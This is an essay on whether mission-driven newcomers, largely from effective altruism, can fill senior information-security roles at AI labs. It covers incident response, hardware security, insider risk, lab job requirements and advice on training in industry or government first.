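# Can a mission-driven community supply the senior security experts AI labs need?

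## What security specialists at AI labs do, and why experience counts

Information security, or infosec, protects information and computer systems from unauthorised access, theft, change or disruption. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), need people who are very good at it, because governments may want what the labs hold and some run large hacking and spying services. Since 2019, people worried about catastrophic risks have urged one another to enter the field. Many of them are early in their careers, and many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The labs therefore seem to have willing beginners to choose from but few experts. Well-informed people disagree about whether a community like this can fill the senior posts, and how.

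Much of the worry is about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's permission and strip out its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, treats the weights as the critical point to defend. Abbey Chaver, a staff member of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a survey of the field, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all drawn on the RAND report in their safety policies.

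The difficulty of defending a lab depends on the threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which routes they would take. A criminal gang after a ransom will often move on to an easier victim. A hacking or spying group backed by a government has the money, staff and patience to work on one company for years, and can recruit an employee if it fails to break the software. In the talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav expect attackers' skill to rise quickly as AI becomes a matter of national security. Anthropic tells applicants in its *Security Labs Engineer* posting that the security it will eventually need is "well beyond where the industry operates today". Recruiters have reasons to make a job sound important, but specialists who study the problem say much the same.

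### Four jobs

An incident responder detects break-ins, contains them and works out what happened. In a quiet week, most of the job is building. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* posting describes this work well. The responder writes the rules that raise alerts, tunes those that fire too often, finds machines that log too little activity, and automates the tedious parts of investigations. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* posting adds playbooks (written steps for a given kind of incident), an on-call rota and leading the response to incidents. The person on call has to decide whether to cut a machine off the network, whom to wake, and whether to let an intruder continue for another hour to see where else they have been, because these decisions can't wait for a manager to read the background. People usually learn this in a security operations centre (where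 analysts watch alerts in shifts), at a government cyber agency, or at a consultancy that companies call after a break-in. A consultant can see more serious intrusions in a year than an in-house team sees in several.

The hardware security specialist works on chips, data-centre equipment and firmware, the low-level software inside a device. An attacker who controls a server's firmware can keep control even after the operating system is completely reinstalled, and the responder's tools, which run above the firmware, may show nothing wrong. Much of the work is therefore verifying what machines are running. With secure boot, each piece of start-up code checks the cryptographic signature on the next piece before running it. With attestation, the machine sends a signed record of what it loaded to another system, which admits it to the fleet or refuses it. Anti-rollback protection stops an attacker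 from reinstalling an old, validly signed version of the firmware that has a known vulnerability.

According to OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* posting, the specialist writes security requirements, presses contract manufacturers for test results, reviews how cryptographic keys get into devices, and considers what leaves the building when a faulty part goes back for repair. The engineer in OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* posting also checks delivered machines against what the vendor claimed to have shipped, and the *Hardware Platform Security Architect* would deal directly with the foundries that make the chips. Few of these decisions have to be made within minutes, but they are hard to pass upwards because the supervisor often cannot check them. Suppose a batch of servers arrives three days before a launch with firmware that does not match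 the vendor's record. Someone has to judge whether the vendor forgot to document an update or somebody tampered with the shipment. The people who can tell have mostly worked for chip designers, server makers or the big cloud companies. Almost nobody can practise bringing a new AI accelerator into service the way a newcomer can practise attacking websites on a laptop at home.

Counterintelligence, which the labs usually advertise as insider risk, deals with staff whom a foreign service has recruited, coerced or planted, and with staff who steal on their own. In the talk *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google, which many people regard as a leader in security, with more than 500 documents about chip designs. According to Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* posting, an investigator there sorts through alerts about unusual access or copying, reads logs, researches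 outside threats to employees, and interviews colleagues, working with the legal and personnel departments. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* also covers suppliers, shipping records and badge logs. Investigators usually have to decide most urgently when to confront a suspect. Interviewing a guilty person too early warns them and ends the flow of evidence, but waiting may let them take the lab's secrets. The suspect may also be innocent and have to go on working there. Investigators tend to learn how to make this decision in police forces, intelligence services, the military or corporate investigations, and a computer science degree does little to teach it.

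The head of security sets policy and argues about it with the chief executive, because every limit on access to the weights slows some researcher down and time spent hardening a data centre may let a competitor get ahead. Hiring, budgets and risk reports take up much of the week. The closest recent advertisement, Anthropic's *Head of Security Risk* (2026), is for a post some way below the top. The holder was to lead four to six risk engineers and, as Anthropic described it, help run a forum in which company leaders decide which risks to accept, meaning which known weaknesses to leave in place for now. The head of security has no supervisor who knows more about security. If stopping a training run is the only way to stop a theft, the head of security has to say so immediately and be believed. People normally reach such posts after running security teams elsewhere.

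These jobs only recently became separate careers at the labs. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team in 2022 was two people, both part-time. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Team Pillars*, now describes nine teams, two of them for hardware and operating systems.

### A login at 2 a.m.

Suppose a first-year analyst gets an alert at 2 a.m. An engineer's account has just logged in to a cluster that holds model weights, from an internet address the engineer has never used. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020) lists both the odd hour and the unfamiliar address as warning signs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote the guide with its counterparts in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

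The analyst can first check for an innocent explanation. The engineer may be travelling or on call, or the login may belong to an AI agent. Anthropic's security staff already manage access for agents that work on research tasks for hours without a person, so activity at 2 a.m. doesn't necessarily mean that a person is working. If none of these explains the login, the analyst can compare it with the account's earlier logins and look for large or oddly timed transfers. The analyst can also look for compression programs running where nobody needs them, because intruders often pack files into archives before taking them out. The analyst can then check whether someone has added a new key for remote access, copy the logs to a safe place, and wake the responder on call. A careful beginner with a checklist will probably do all of this about as well as anyone.

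The five agencies warn that first responders commonly make the mistake of taking the obvious next steps too early: resetting the engineer's password, blocking the strange address and shutting the machine down. Shutting down a machine destroys the contents of its memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the intruder ran. Resetting one password may not keep the intruder out, because someone who has stolen one has probably stolen others, and in the worst case controls the company's central login system and can forge credentials. Attackers can easily switch to a new address, so blocking one mainly stops the defenders from seeing what the attacker is doing. Even probing the suspicious address, or discussing the case on the company's own network, can reveal that the defenders are watching. An intruder who learns this may hide better or start damaging systems. CISA (2020), the US government's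 cyber defence agency, drew attention to the same errors when the guide came out.

The agencies prefer that responders gather evidence quietly and then remove the intruder completely. But they were writing for organisations in general, and model weights differ from most of what such organisations lose, because a thief needs only one copy and the lab cannot undo the theft. If a large transfer out of the cluster has begun, cutting the connection at once is probably right, even though it warns the intruder and loses evidence. If no data is leaving and the login looks like somebody testing a stolen password, cutting the connection loses the chance to find the other stolen accounts. Responders also have intermediate options, such as reducing an account's privileges so that it still works but reaches less, which the agencies suggest when it is important not to alert the attacker.

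To choose between these, a responder has to guess who the intruder is, how many ways in they have, and what they will do if they realize they've been detected, all from a few minutes of data. A playbook can list the options, but the responder still has to make those guesses. Someone who once reset a password in a hurry, and saw the intruder return a week later through an overlooked account, will look for other accounts the intruder could use before resetting the next password.

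The responder may also need the other three specialists before morning. If the login came from the engineer's own laptop, the insider-risk investigator should help decide who calls the engineer. If it came through a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators operate a server remotely, the hardware specialist has to judge whether anyone can trust the machine again. The head of security decides whether to halt the cluster. Someone must also keep everyone working from the same facts, and Anthropic has sought a senior manager to act as incident commander, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Incident Manager, Detection and Response* listing.

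The analyst in the example does not need to be senior, provided they notice the login, preserve the evidence and wake the right person. CISA (2025) drew lessons from a real case that began with security alerts, and stressed prompt patching, response planning and active monitoring. A company does most of that work before an incident, and junior staff can do a large share of it. But the lab still needs an experienced person whom the analyst can call.

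### What the labs ask for

The 2026 postings show how much experience the labs want for these jobs. Each date is either the day an advertisement was posted or a day it was online.

| Job | Lab | Date | Experience requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responder | Anthropic | January 2026 | 3+ years of software engineering and/or 5+ years of detection, response or threat hunting |
| Incident responder, Asia-Pacific | OpenAI | August 2026 | Hands-on detection or response work; no number of years |
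| Hardware security engineer | OpenAI | November 2026 | 7+ years, or exceptional accomplishments showing equal expertise |
| Hardware security architect | OpenAI | August 2026 | 10+ years in industry |
| Host assurance engineer | OpenAI | September 2026 | Deep expertise in at least one relevant field; no number of years |
| Insider-risk investigator | Anthropic | April 2026 | 5–8 years, with 3–5 years of investigative interviews |
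| Investigator for hardware programmes | OpenAI | July 2026 | 8+ years of investigations |
| Head of security risk | Anthropic | January 2026 | 15+ years, with at least 5–7 leading people |

Two other OpenAI postings show the range of experience the company sought. For its *Global Detection and Response Lead*, online in June 2026, OpenAI wanted more than ten years in the field and a Top Secret clearance, or eligibility for one. For its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, online in September, it wanted at least five years and said it was looking for mid-level and senior people.

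None of these is a beginner's job, but the stated years of experience are only a rough guide. Read literally, Anthropic's wording for responders would admit a software engineer with three years' practice and no security background. Anthropic also changed its requirements for investigators within months. Its *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* posting from February 2026 set the minimum at eight years, five of them with interviewing experience. By April the figures had dropped to those in the table, for the same salary and nearly the same duties. An August version, *Insider Risk Investigator*, kept the lower figures but added a year or two in the private sector, which would rule out somebody coming straight from government service. Perhaps the eight-year minimum had brought in too few candidates, or perhaps the team had by then hired its most senior member and could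 take someone less experienced. Public information doesn't settle the question. Anthropic also encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement, and the people a lab hires may differ from those it advertised for.

Years of experience are only a proxy for seniority, because some people become senior in four years and some never do. The jobs repeatedly require independence. Anthropic wants responders who can lead projects "with little guidance", and both labs want investigators who can run a case with minimal supervision. That is close to a usable definition of a senior specialist, someone with enough practice to make security decisions unsupervised and to train others.

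### Three kinds of shortage

A shortage of AI security talent can mean that too few people apply, too few applicants are experts, or too few experts can train others. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The case for a shortage of applicants is the weakest. *AI security* (2026), a career review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact work, does describe a shortage of people throughout the field. But it also reports "far more junior than senior talent" and says that experienced security professionals can learn the necessary AI much more easily than AI specialists can learn security. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board was still listing Anthropic's incident responder job in late 2026, so openings are not hard to find. However, the labs do not publish how many people apply or how good they are, so the belief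 that beginners are plentiful rests on the impressions of advisers and funders who talk to many of them.

Chaver says one of the main things the field lacks is mid-career security engineers from AI labs, the largest cloud companies or national security work. She estimates that about 120 people, the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full-time, have significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure with the gravest risks in mind. She calls her investigation relatively shallow, and the figure leaves out the many people who do ordinary security work at the labs, so it covers only a small specialty. Both 80,000 Hours and Chaver describe something like a seniority bottleneck, in which a shortage of experienced people limits good security work more than a shortage of willing people or money does.

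The shortage of trainers gets less attention than the shortage of experts, but it determines whether beginners can ever become experts. A beginner learns to handle the 2 a.m. login by deciding what to do in front of someone who can explain what was wrong with the decision. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues in AI security may have no security experience themselves and that newcomers should expect to work without much feedback. This warning applies best to small research organisations. The labs do have senior staff, and they make teaching part of the job. Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer*, who needs five to fifteen or more years of software engineering, must also mentor other engineers, and OpenAI expects its detection and response lead to mentor too. But the lab depends on these people in an emergency, and reviewing a junior's work takes time away from their own. Some excellent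 specialists also teach badly, so a lab can hire one and still have nobody to train beginners. A course that sends fifty more newcomers into the field would ease a shortage of applicants but at first worsen the shortage of trainers, because all fifty need someone to check their work.

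## The case for training committed newcomers

A community with many willing beginners and few experts can try to turn some of the beginners into experts. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser argued for doing this in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), and much later advice builds on their argument. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, a risk of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control of advanced AI. Both worked on these risks at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and wrote from their experience there but not on the organization's behalf.

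### The argument of 2019

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and other attackers to target the leading AI projects with growing skill and money. They thought a theft could let somebody malicious or careless deploy a very advanced system first, and could also make competition between developers more frantic, leaving less time for safety research and testing. They added in a footnote that a lab's leaders will more readily spend time on safety checks if they are confident that nobody will steal the system in the meantime.

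Zabel and Muehlhauser made a similar argument about biology. People who study how to stop a bioweapon often have to write down how one might succeed, and a hostile government would want their list of gaps in the world's medical defences. Zabel and Muehlhauser believed that some states were running bioweapons programmes, and that states were also the most likely to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. A small research group working on pandemics could therefore face the same attackers as an AI lab, with far less money for security.

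The next premise is that most senior security experts would reasonably turn down jobs at organisations that work on catastrophic risks. Senior security professionals repeatedly told the pair that it was a "seller's market". A talented expert could choose between jobs running large teams on interesting problems, with six- to seven-figure pay. Organisations that work on catastrophic risks were offering an unusual job that carried less prestige and would do less for the expert's later career.

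People who already worry about catastrophic risks should find the same offer more attractive, because they value the work itself. Zabel and Muehlhauser also expected them to do the job differently, perhaps concentrating more on defending against states and on problems peculiar to very advanced AI, or, in biosecurity, working more with academics and think tanks. They might also be more used to making explicit forecasts and cost-effectiveness estimates, which would help them work with colleagues who think in those terms. But Zabel and Muehlhauser were comparing people "with similar levels of experience and innate talent", so their argument gives a lab a reason to prefer a committed expert to an indifferent one, but not to prefer a committed beginner to an indifferent expert.

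Someone who trains in security and never finds a job that reduces catastrophic risk still has skills that other employers pay well for. In 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* repeated this point, describing the path as having "limited personal downsides". 80,000 Hours staff had also spoken to many people at important organisations, particularly AI labs, who often said that security posts mattered a great deal and were hard to fill. Many of these organisations wanted people who cared about reducing catastrophic risk.

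Zabel and Muehlhauser concluded that some people who care about catastrophic risks should seriously consider training in security, probably on a top industry team or perhaps in government. They thought the best candidates would already have a technical background, learn security fairly quickly, and be willing to work in the field even if no job in catastrophic risk came up. Candidates would also need discretion and a security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail.

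### Open Philanthropy's search

The pair had reason to think experts were hard to hire. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert to help the organisations it funded, and it still had not found one when the post came out sixteen months later. The expert was to judge which protective measures were feasible and how far they would deter an attacker, help grantees adopt them, and build up a field of specialists concerned with catastrophic risks.

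The job was hard to fill partly because of the seller's market and partly because it combined tasks that didn't match a familiar title such as security analyst or chief information security officer, which put off risk-averse candidates. Most security staff protect one organisation, but this person would have looked after a funder and several grantees with quite different needs. In the comments under the post, Zabel and Muehlhauser added that they had struggled to find experienced people who readily adapted standard security thinking to unusual threat models.

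Open Philanthropy also found it hard to attract security candidates and to tell which ones were good, because its staff knew little about the field. They were particularly cautious because the new hire would probably see sensitive information and learn exactly where the weak points were. Grantees might also feel unable to turn away an expert their funder had sent, even if they had misgivings, so a bad hire would affect other organisations too.

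One reader of the post was puzzled, having hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. The reader guessed that someone who could protect even an unusual arrangement of Amazon cloud services was available for $200 an hour or more, and suggested that Zabel and Muehlhauser might really be looking for people who could invent new cryptography. They answered that this might sometimes be useful, but that they mainly wanted something closer to a "security officer", who would think through new threats, including targeted attacks by states, and develop partly custom systems to meet them. The officer would also find out from users how much inconvenience they would tolerate, and perhaps train them. A contractor could do routine cloud work. Open Philanthropy had already tried a few consultants, and they had not met its needs.

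So the search is evidence of a shortage of people with unusually good judgment, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to hire routine security staff. It was also a single search by an employer that knew the field poorly. The labs, by contrast, advertise recognisable jobs and have security staff who can interview candidates, and a security engineer's later employers will now know what OpenAI is. The premise about odd jobs and low prestige still fits small non-profits, but it fits the labs much less well than it may have in 2019. The seller's market is the factor most likely to apply to both.

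The same funder, Open Philanthropy, has since advertised one security job that a committed newcomer could apply for, a Security Associate or Lead on its biosecurity team in autumn 2023. The salary was about $114,000 to $146,000 a year, near the bottom of the pay range that Zabel and Muehlhauser had given for talented experts. Open Philanthropy wanted someone who had a security mindset and shared the team's mission of preventing biological catastrophes. Experience in information security was ideal but "not required". The job was smaller than the 2018 one, since the holder would mostly provide secure computer systems for one team, fix whatever its members found awkward, and respond to incidents.

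Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* advertised a 2026 hiring round that included an AI information security specialist, who would join Muehlhauser's team and fund other people's work. In a comment that May on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that specialist roles such as "infosec expert" more or less require several years of work experience. But he said generalist grantmakers could often come straight from university, and several such hires had done very well. He added that his organisation can hire only so many people early in their careers before it needs more experienced managers to take them on.

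### Why a lab cannot wait

The best-known account of how hard security hiring can be comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), by Wiblin and Harris, he said he had "never seen such a hiring nightmare" as Open Philanthropy's search for a security specialist. When he asked one security professional to look out for candidates, the professional laughed and told him that everybody asked for that, and that all the good people already had exciting jobs that paid a huge amount and barely required them to work.

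Karnofsky was probably talking about the search that Zabel and Muehlhauser had described, so his story shouldn't count as a second case. The interview disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, and that Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which published it. These ties don't make his story untrue, but much of the public evidence for a hiring crisis comes from one funder and people close to it. The labs' statements to 80,000 Hours are more independent, although they were reported second-hand and without figures.

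Karnofsky's more useful contribution was his answer to the objection he hears most often, that AI companies could just hire the best people from the large, established security profession. He allowed that the labs might one day be able to, but thought in 2023 that they were nowhere near it. Even then, he argued, a company could not hire a great team and have great security the next day. It has to think about the problems years in advance and build its culture, practices and operations around them, because security is not something newcomers can "bolt onto" a company.

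Suppose a lab's researchers have spent five years copying model weights to whichever machine is convenient. Their software and deadlines now depend on this, and the people they have hired probably expect it. A new head of security can ban the copying on the first day, but much of the research will then stop until somebody rebuilds the tools. If the lab had restricted copying when it had thirty employees, it would have had far less to rebuild.

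Karnofsky also argued that security is worth having even if it can't keep every state out. Better defences may force a thief to spend more money, run a greater risk of getting caught and take several more months. If AI is improving quickly, the lab may have a better system by the time the thief has the old one. Some of the work, he added, is getting companies to do things that everybody in security already knows they should do, which takes persistence and many attempts. 80,000 Hours replayed these passages two years later in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025).

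If Karnofsky is right, committed people may join a lab early, when its security team is tiny and most of the profession has no reason to notice it. The 2019 post hardly mentions this advantage. Jeffrey Ladish, one of Anthropic's two part-time security staff in 2022, was also trying to bring more people into the field. That year he and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, published a follow-up to the 2019 post, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which asked the effective altruist community to make security a priority. In 2023 Karnofsky thought the community had "kind of screwed up" by not emphasising security more. He was less sure that things would have gone better if the labs had been full of worried security staff and had only a few people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

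However, experience is also more valuable early on, because a company's first security staff make the decisions that are hardest to undo and may have nobody to ask. A beginner who joins at that stage can do a lot of good under an experienced colleague, but one working alone may spend five years forming habits that a successor has to undo. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports training people well before the labs need them, and gives much less support to putting untrained people in charge early.

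### Will the newcomers become experts in time?

In the same interview, the host, Robert Wiblin, suggested that listeners could have a child and train the child in information security, so that help would arrive in 30 years. He later recorded a note explaining that this was a joke about how hard it is to fill senior posts. But it points to a gap in the argument, because even if experts are scarce and committed people are willing to train, the newcomers may take too long to become experts or never become experts.

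Zabel and Muehlhauser expected the training to be "very challenging", did not know what it would involve or how many of those who tried would succeed, and said they were "especially wary of making strong recommendations". They advised people to switch only if they could accept the risk of not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. When a reader asked what would make the training so hard, they said it was mainly the technical difficulty, and to a lesser extent the need to keep secrets for long periods and the unusual combination of talents. The reader then asked whether the bar was closer to "people who struggled with maths at school should probably look elsewhere" or to an extremely rare gift, and they said it was closer to the first. That is encouraging for somebody deciding whether to start, but they still wouldn't know how likely they were to become the kind of security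 officer Open Philanthropy couldn't find.

Another reader, who had once tried to hire a security officer, was more doubtful. This reader thought that people who are good at security seem to share a way of thinking that is hard to describe, and that people who choose a career in security might be less likely to become good at it than people who choose machine learning are to become good at that. The problem might be worst for broad roles, since someone who learns to secure web browsers may struggle to apply the lessons to biosecurity. These claims are bold and unsubstantiated, as the reader acknowledged. But Zabel and Muehlhauser most wanted to fill the broad roles.

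The proposal could still work even if few trainees succeed. Wiblin thought that one outstanding person could make a real difference, and the pair expected that only dozens of specialists would be needed within ten years. Suppose the need is 25 and one trainee in ten becomes good enough. Then 250 people have to start, and 225 of them will do something else. That may be acceptable if the 225 find decent jobs and would not have done more good in another field, and if somebody has time to teach all 250. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real one could easily be several times higher or lower.

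The safety net is also weaker for some people than for others. In an older interview that 80,000 Hours included in its 2025 compilation, the security expert Bruce Schneier said there were far more jobs than people "at all levels", and that companies hired people with general skills and trained them at work. But Schneier (2023), in *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, endorsed a less cheerful account, in which hiring managers want a network security engineer who already understands networks, not someone who is merely interested in security. An "entry-level" job often requires two or three years of work in a related field. A software engineer who moves into security can probably rely on the safety net, but a philosophy graduate with a strong sense of mission and an online certificate should be more careful.

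When a reader asked for arguments against the career, Muehlhauser recalled that the main concern in earlier conversations had been whether there would be enough high-impact security jobs over the next couple of decades to justify the training. He thought there would probably be fewer than in AI policy, but still a substantial number. Few people were focused on catastrophic risks, and few of those would suit security work, so even if many of the suitable ones entered the field, they might not meet the need.

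This is a fair answer to a worry about the number of jobs, but it doesn't address their seniority. If the open jobs are senior and the willing people are junior, a lab can have unfilled jobs while trainees cannot find work. 80,000 Hours reports an imbalance between junior and senior talent that would have this effect.

The argument for training newcomers was therefore stronger in 2019 than it is now. A software engineer who moved into security that summer could have more than seven years of practice by December 2026, which on paper is enough for several jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertised this year. Someone who moved after hearing Karnofsky in the summer of 2023 would have a little over three. Someone who starts this month will reach seven years at the end of 2033, and will help with the senior shortage only if it lasts until then or if a good newcomer can learn the job much faster.

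## The case for years in industry or government first

The best-known advisers mostly recommended that newcomers to security spend their first few years somewhere such as a large technology company, a bank or a government cyber agency, and move later to the organisations they hope to protect. These larger employers have experienced staff and established practices, and they face regular attacks. A small non-profit may have one security specialist or none, so a beginner there may have nobody to ask whether a decision was right.

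### How the advice developed

In 2019 the case for working in industry or government first was only a guess. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested training at Google or another major technology company, or "maybe" at the National Security Agency (NSA) or GCHQ, the American and British electronic spying agencies. They noted that some large security companies and government bodies train graduates who have a technical background, but the people they had consulted disagreed about the best route. A reader whose employer had at least ten security teams, most of them apparently quite specialised, asked which jobs would be good preparation. The answer was a job that covers many kinds of problem, involves defending against very capable attackers and requires some new solutions, a combination that few entry-level jobs can offer.

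Jarrah Bloomfield turned the guess into a plan in *Information security in high-impact areas* (2023), a career review for 80,000 Hours. It begins with the theft of emails from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Podesta received a forged warning about his password, and a campaign aide wrote that it was "legitimate", though he later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The aide had also supplied a safe link for changing the password, but somebody clicked the one in the forged warning. Bloomfield pointed out that, ideally, an organisation's practices are robust enough that one slip doesn't lead to a breach.

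Beginners can most easily learn good security practices where they already exist. Bloomfield advised people to spend their first few years wherever they would learn fastest, because small high-impact organisations probably can't teach them across a range of technical areas. In a mature organisation, they can see what good security looks like, ask experienced colleagues what is feasible, and learn why even good organisations fall short.

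Bloomfield preferred broad defensive jobs, such as security analyst or security engineer. A small organisation that can afford only one specialist needs somebody who can look after laptops, cloud systems, applications and staff accounts. People who can't get a security job at first can start on an IT help desk, since many security staff came from other IT work. Once they have the skills, they should look mainly for an employer whose work is important.

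Karnofsky gave similar advice in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023), on his blog Cold Takes. For information security, he asked for existing expertise or a willingness to start in junior roles that were "likely not AI". He thought security was an easier path than alignment research because a large community of security people outside AI could act as mentors. He explained in a footnote that the field could still be neglected despite having so many mentors, because most good security people don't work on AI and the rest of the economy badly needs them too.

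*AGI safety career advice* applies the same reasoning to alignment research, where a beginner's best mentor may work on another subject.

By 2026 the advice to beginners had changed. In its review of AI security, 80,000 Hours recommends the career mainly to people who already have security experience. It advises people early in their careers to become expert quickly in one narrow area, such as a particular method of verifying hardware, or to join a research fellowship or a leading academic group. It also urges them to start as soon as they can, because the work is urgent. It does not suggest spending several years at a bank, although Bloomfield is among the people it thanks in the review.

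The two reviews cover somewhat different jobs. A non-profit's only security officer needs breadth, while a research group or a lab with nine security teams can use a specialist. The change between the reviews is therefore weak evidence that general training was a mistake. It mostly reflects a greater sense of urgency and a narrower idea of the work.

The claim that small organisations can't mentor beginners also has exceptions. In *AI Security Interviews*, Lucas suggests that an employer without enough expertise can budget for outside help and introduce a new hire to the teams that test AI systems at companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. That could work well for occasional questions. It would help less during an overnight incident, because an outside mentor has no access to the logs and may not be allowed to see them. At the big labs, a newcomer's main obstacle is the experience listed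 in job postings.

### Where to spend the years

One commenter on the 2019 post wrote that a good training ground should provide technical mentors, real attacks to respond to, practice in attacking systems, and experience of persuading non-technical colleagues to accept security measures. The commenter had led security at Reserve, a cryptocurrency start-up, and was probably Jeffrey Ladish, who held that job and later contributed to Bloomfield's review. Each kind of employer provides some of these things well and others poorly.

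Large technology companies probably offer the best mentors, and Google has also had to defend itself against governments. In an interview in 80,000 Hours' 2025 compilation, Bruce Schneier recalled that both Chinese hackers and the NSA had got into Google's systems, and that the company had since done a great deal of work on its defences. He thought it was probably secure against most state attacks. Very few other employers can give a junior engineer the chance to study defences that staff strengthened after real attacks by states.

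However, working at such a well-equipped company can leave gaps in what people learn. Nova DasSarma of Anthropic, in another interview in the 80,000 Hours compilation, expected people to get more mentorship at a company like Google but warned that it had already solved many of the hard problems for them. Engineers there launch products by following a set procedure with tools that other people have built, whereas engineers at the start-ups where DasSarma had worked had to choose their own tools and design every system from scratch. DasSarma suggested that people at large companies take on their own projects to test whether they can apply what they have learned. Large companies also divide work into narrow roles, and the 2019 commenter noted that some of their technical security staff never have to persuade anyone outside security to change anything.

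A start-up can provide that experience very early. The commenter was responsible for all security at Reserve and learned how to get people to follow good practices there. But most start-ups don't value security, and the commenter advised against joining one without strong signs that it does. A cryptocurrency company has an unusually good reason to care, because a thief can take its money directly. A start-up may also have no senior security staff, which is the same problem a beginner faces at a small non-profit.

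The gap between the best and worst jobs is widest in government service. A co-author of the 2019 post told the commenter that somebody with a strong security clearance might learn classified information about repelling state-backed hackers. The commenter expected senior jobs at the NSA or CIA to be valuable, but thought junior staff would have less choice of problems and fewer good mentors. Bloomfield thought specialised government agencies offer experience that is hard to get elsewhere, but warned that established bureaucracies often resist change.

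An exchange under Bloomfield's review shows how that experience can help. A commenter with more than six years in security, at the Israel Defense Forces and two start-ups, wanted organisations with strong AI capabilities to use air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. Someone replied that even experts on industrial control systems advise against this because staff end up carrying data across on infected USB drives, and that AI research needs far too much outside data. The veteran had developed software on an air-gapped network where the computers blocked USB drives and staff moved files by a set procedure. The veteran said the aim was to make attacks very costly, since nobody can make them impossible.

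Schneier was less impressed by air gaps. He said in the 80,000 Hours compilation that viruses tended to reach SIPRNet, a classified American network, within 24 hours, though his information was a few years old. The veteran may have been wrong about what suits an AI lab, but had first-hand knowledge of air gaps, which most civilian engineers have only read about.

Government contractors offer a compromise. One commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that someone could join a company such as Raytheon, get a clearance and do security work for the government at significantly better pay. How much a beginner learns probably depends on the contract, which may involve working with an agency's best people or doing little except compliance forms.

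Security consultancies expose people to many different systems. The 2019 commenter named Trail of Bits, NCC Group and FireEye as places to get experience that is hard to find elsewhere. But consultants often have little choice of clients, as Bloomfield noted, and may leave before the client has fixed anything. Bloomfield also listed companies that make security software as good places to learn. The Israeli veteran, however, thought effective altruist organisations mainly need people who can set up and run such products rather than write them.

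When asked for the best way into security, Schneier advised people to take "a random path" and try different jobs to see what interested them, because the field runs from mathematics to policy and people do better at work that excites them. ISACA's *Navigating the Future* describes its writer's own similar career, from software developer to ethical hacker, application security consultant and finally security leader at Amazon's cloud business, and credits the mix. Schneier's advice suits somebody who wants a satisfying career in security, but it is riskier for anyone who wants to be useful to an AI lab by 2030.

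The team a beginner joins may matter more than the type of employer. Many organisations run a security department mainly to satisfy regulators and auditors, and Bloomfield warned that security staff quite often realise they have very little effect. A beginner could spend three years in such a department and learn mostly how to pass an audit. Before accepting a job, they should ask what the team changed after its last serious incident.

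### Does practising attack teach defence?

The 2019 commenter thought there was "no substitute for actually learning how to attack a system". One reason, Sella Nevo said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), is that nobody has a good way to show from first principles that a system is secure, so the field advances mainly when people find new weaknesses and work out how to fix them. One badly written line of code can undermine everything else, and the best way to find it may be to let a talented team try to steal the weights. Chaver likewise says that organisations developing new protections for AI need people who can attack at the level of a state, to make sure the protections hold.

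The Israeli veteran, by contrast, cautioned against "practicing attacking for years as preparation for defending", but didn't say it was certainly a mistake. Bloomfield thought attacking jobs such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break in, could be valuable, but they may not give as broad a view of a company's security or any first-hand experience of putting protections in place. For example, a tester can report that 400 employees have access they don't need and then go on to the next client, while the defender has to remove that access without stopping those employees from doing their jobs.

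People hired to test a company's security by breaking in may not get much practice at behaving like spies. Nevo said that companies often judge these teams by whether they got in, and much less by whether anyone noticed. A foreign intelligence service that wants to keep stealing has to take great care to go unnoticed.

These people disagree mainly about how long to spend on attacking systems. Bloomfield also encouraged beginners to try ethical hacking, to get a feel for how systems fail. A year of it would probably help almost anyone, including incident responders, who have to guess an intruder's next move. Five years make sense mainly for someone who wants to test defences for a living, and the labs are large enough to employ such people. Someone who wants to run security for a forty-person research group would learn more from a few years of persuading people to adopt security measures.

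### Which training suits which job

Incident responders have the widest choice of employers where they can gain experience, because every large organisation suffers attacks. For work against states, the kind of attacker they have faced matters as much as the number of years. Anthropic's *Senior Staff Security Engineer Threat Intelligence* posting, for a job that involves tracking particular hacking groups, calls for experience at "an organization facing sophisticated adversaries", detailed knowledge of specific state or criminal groups, and production-quality programming in Python. Neither an intelligence analyst who can't program nor a good engineer who has dealt only with ordinary criminals would meet these requirements.

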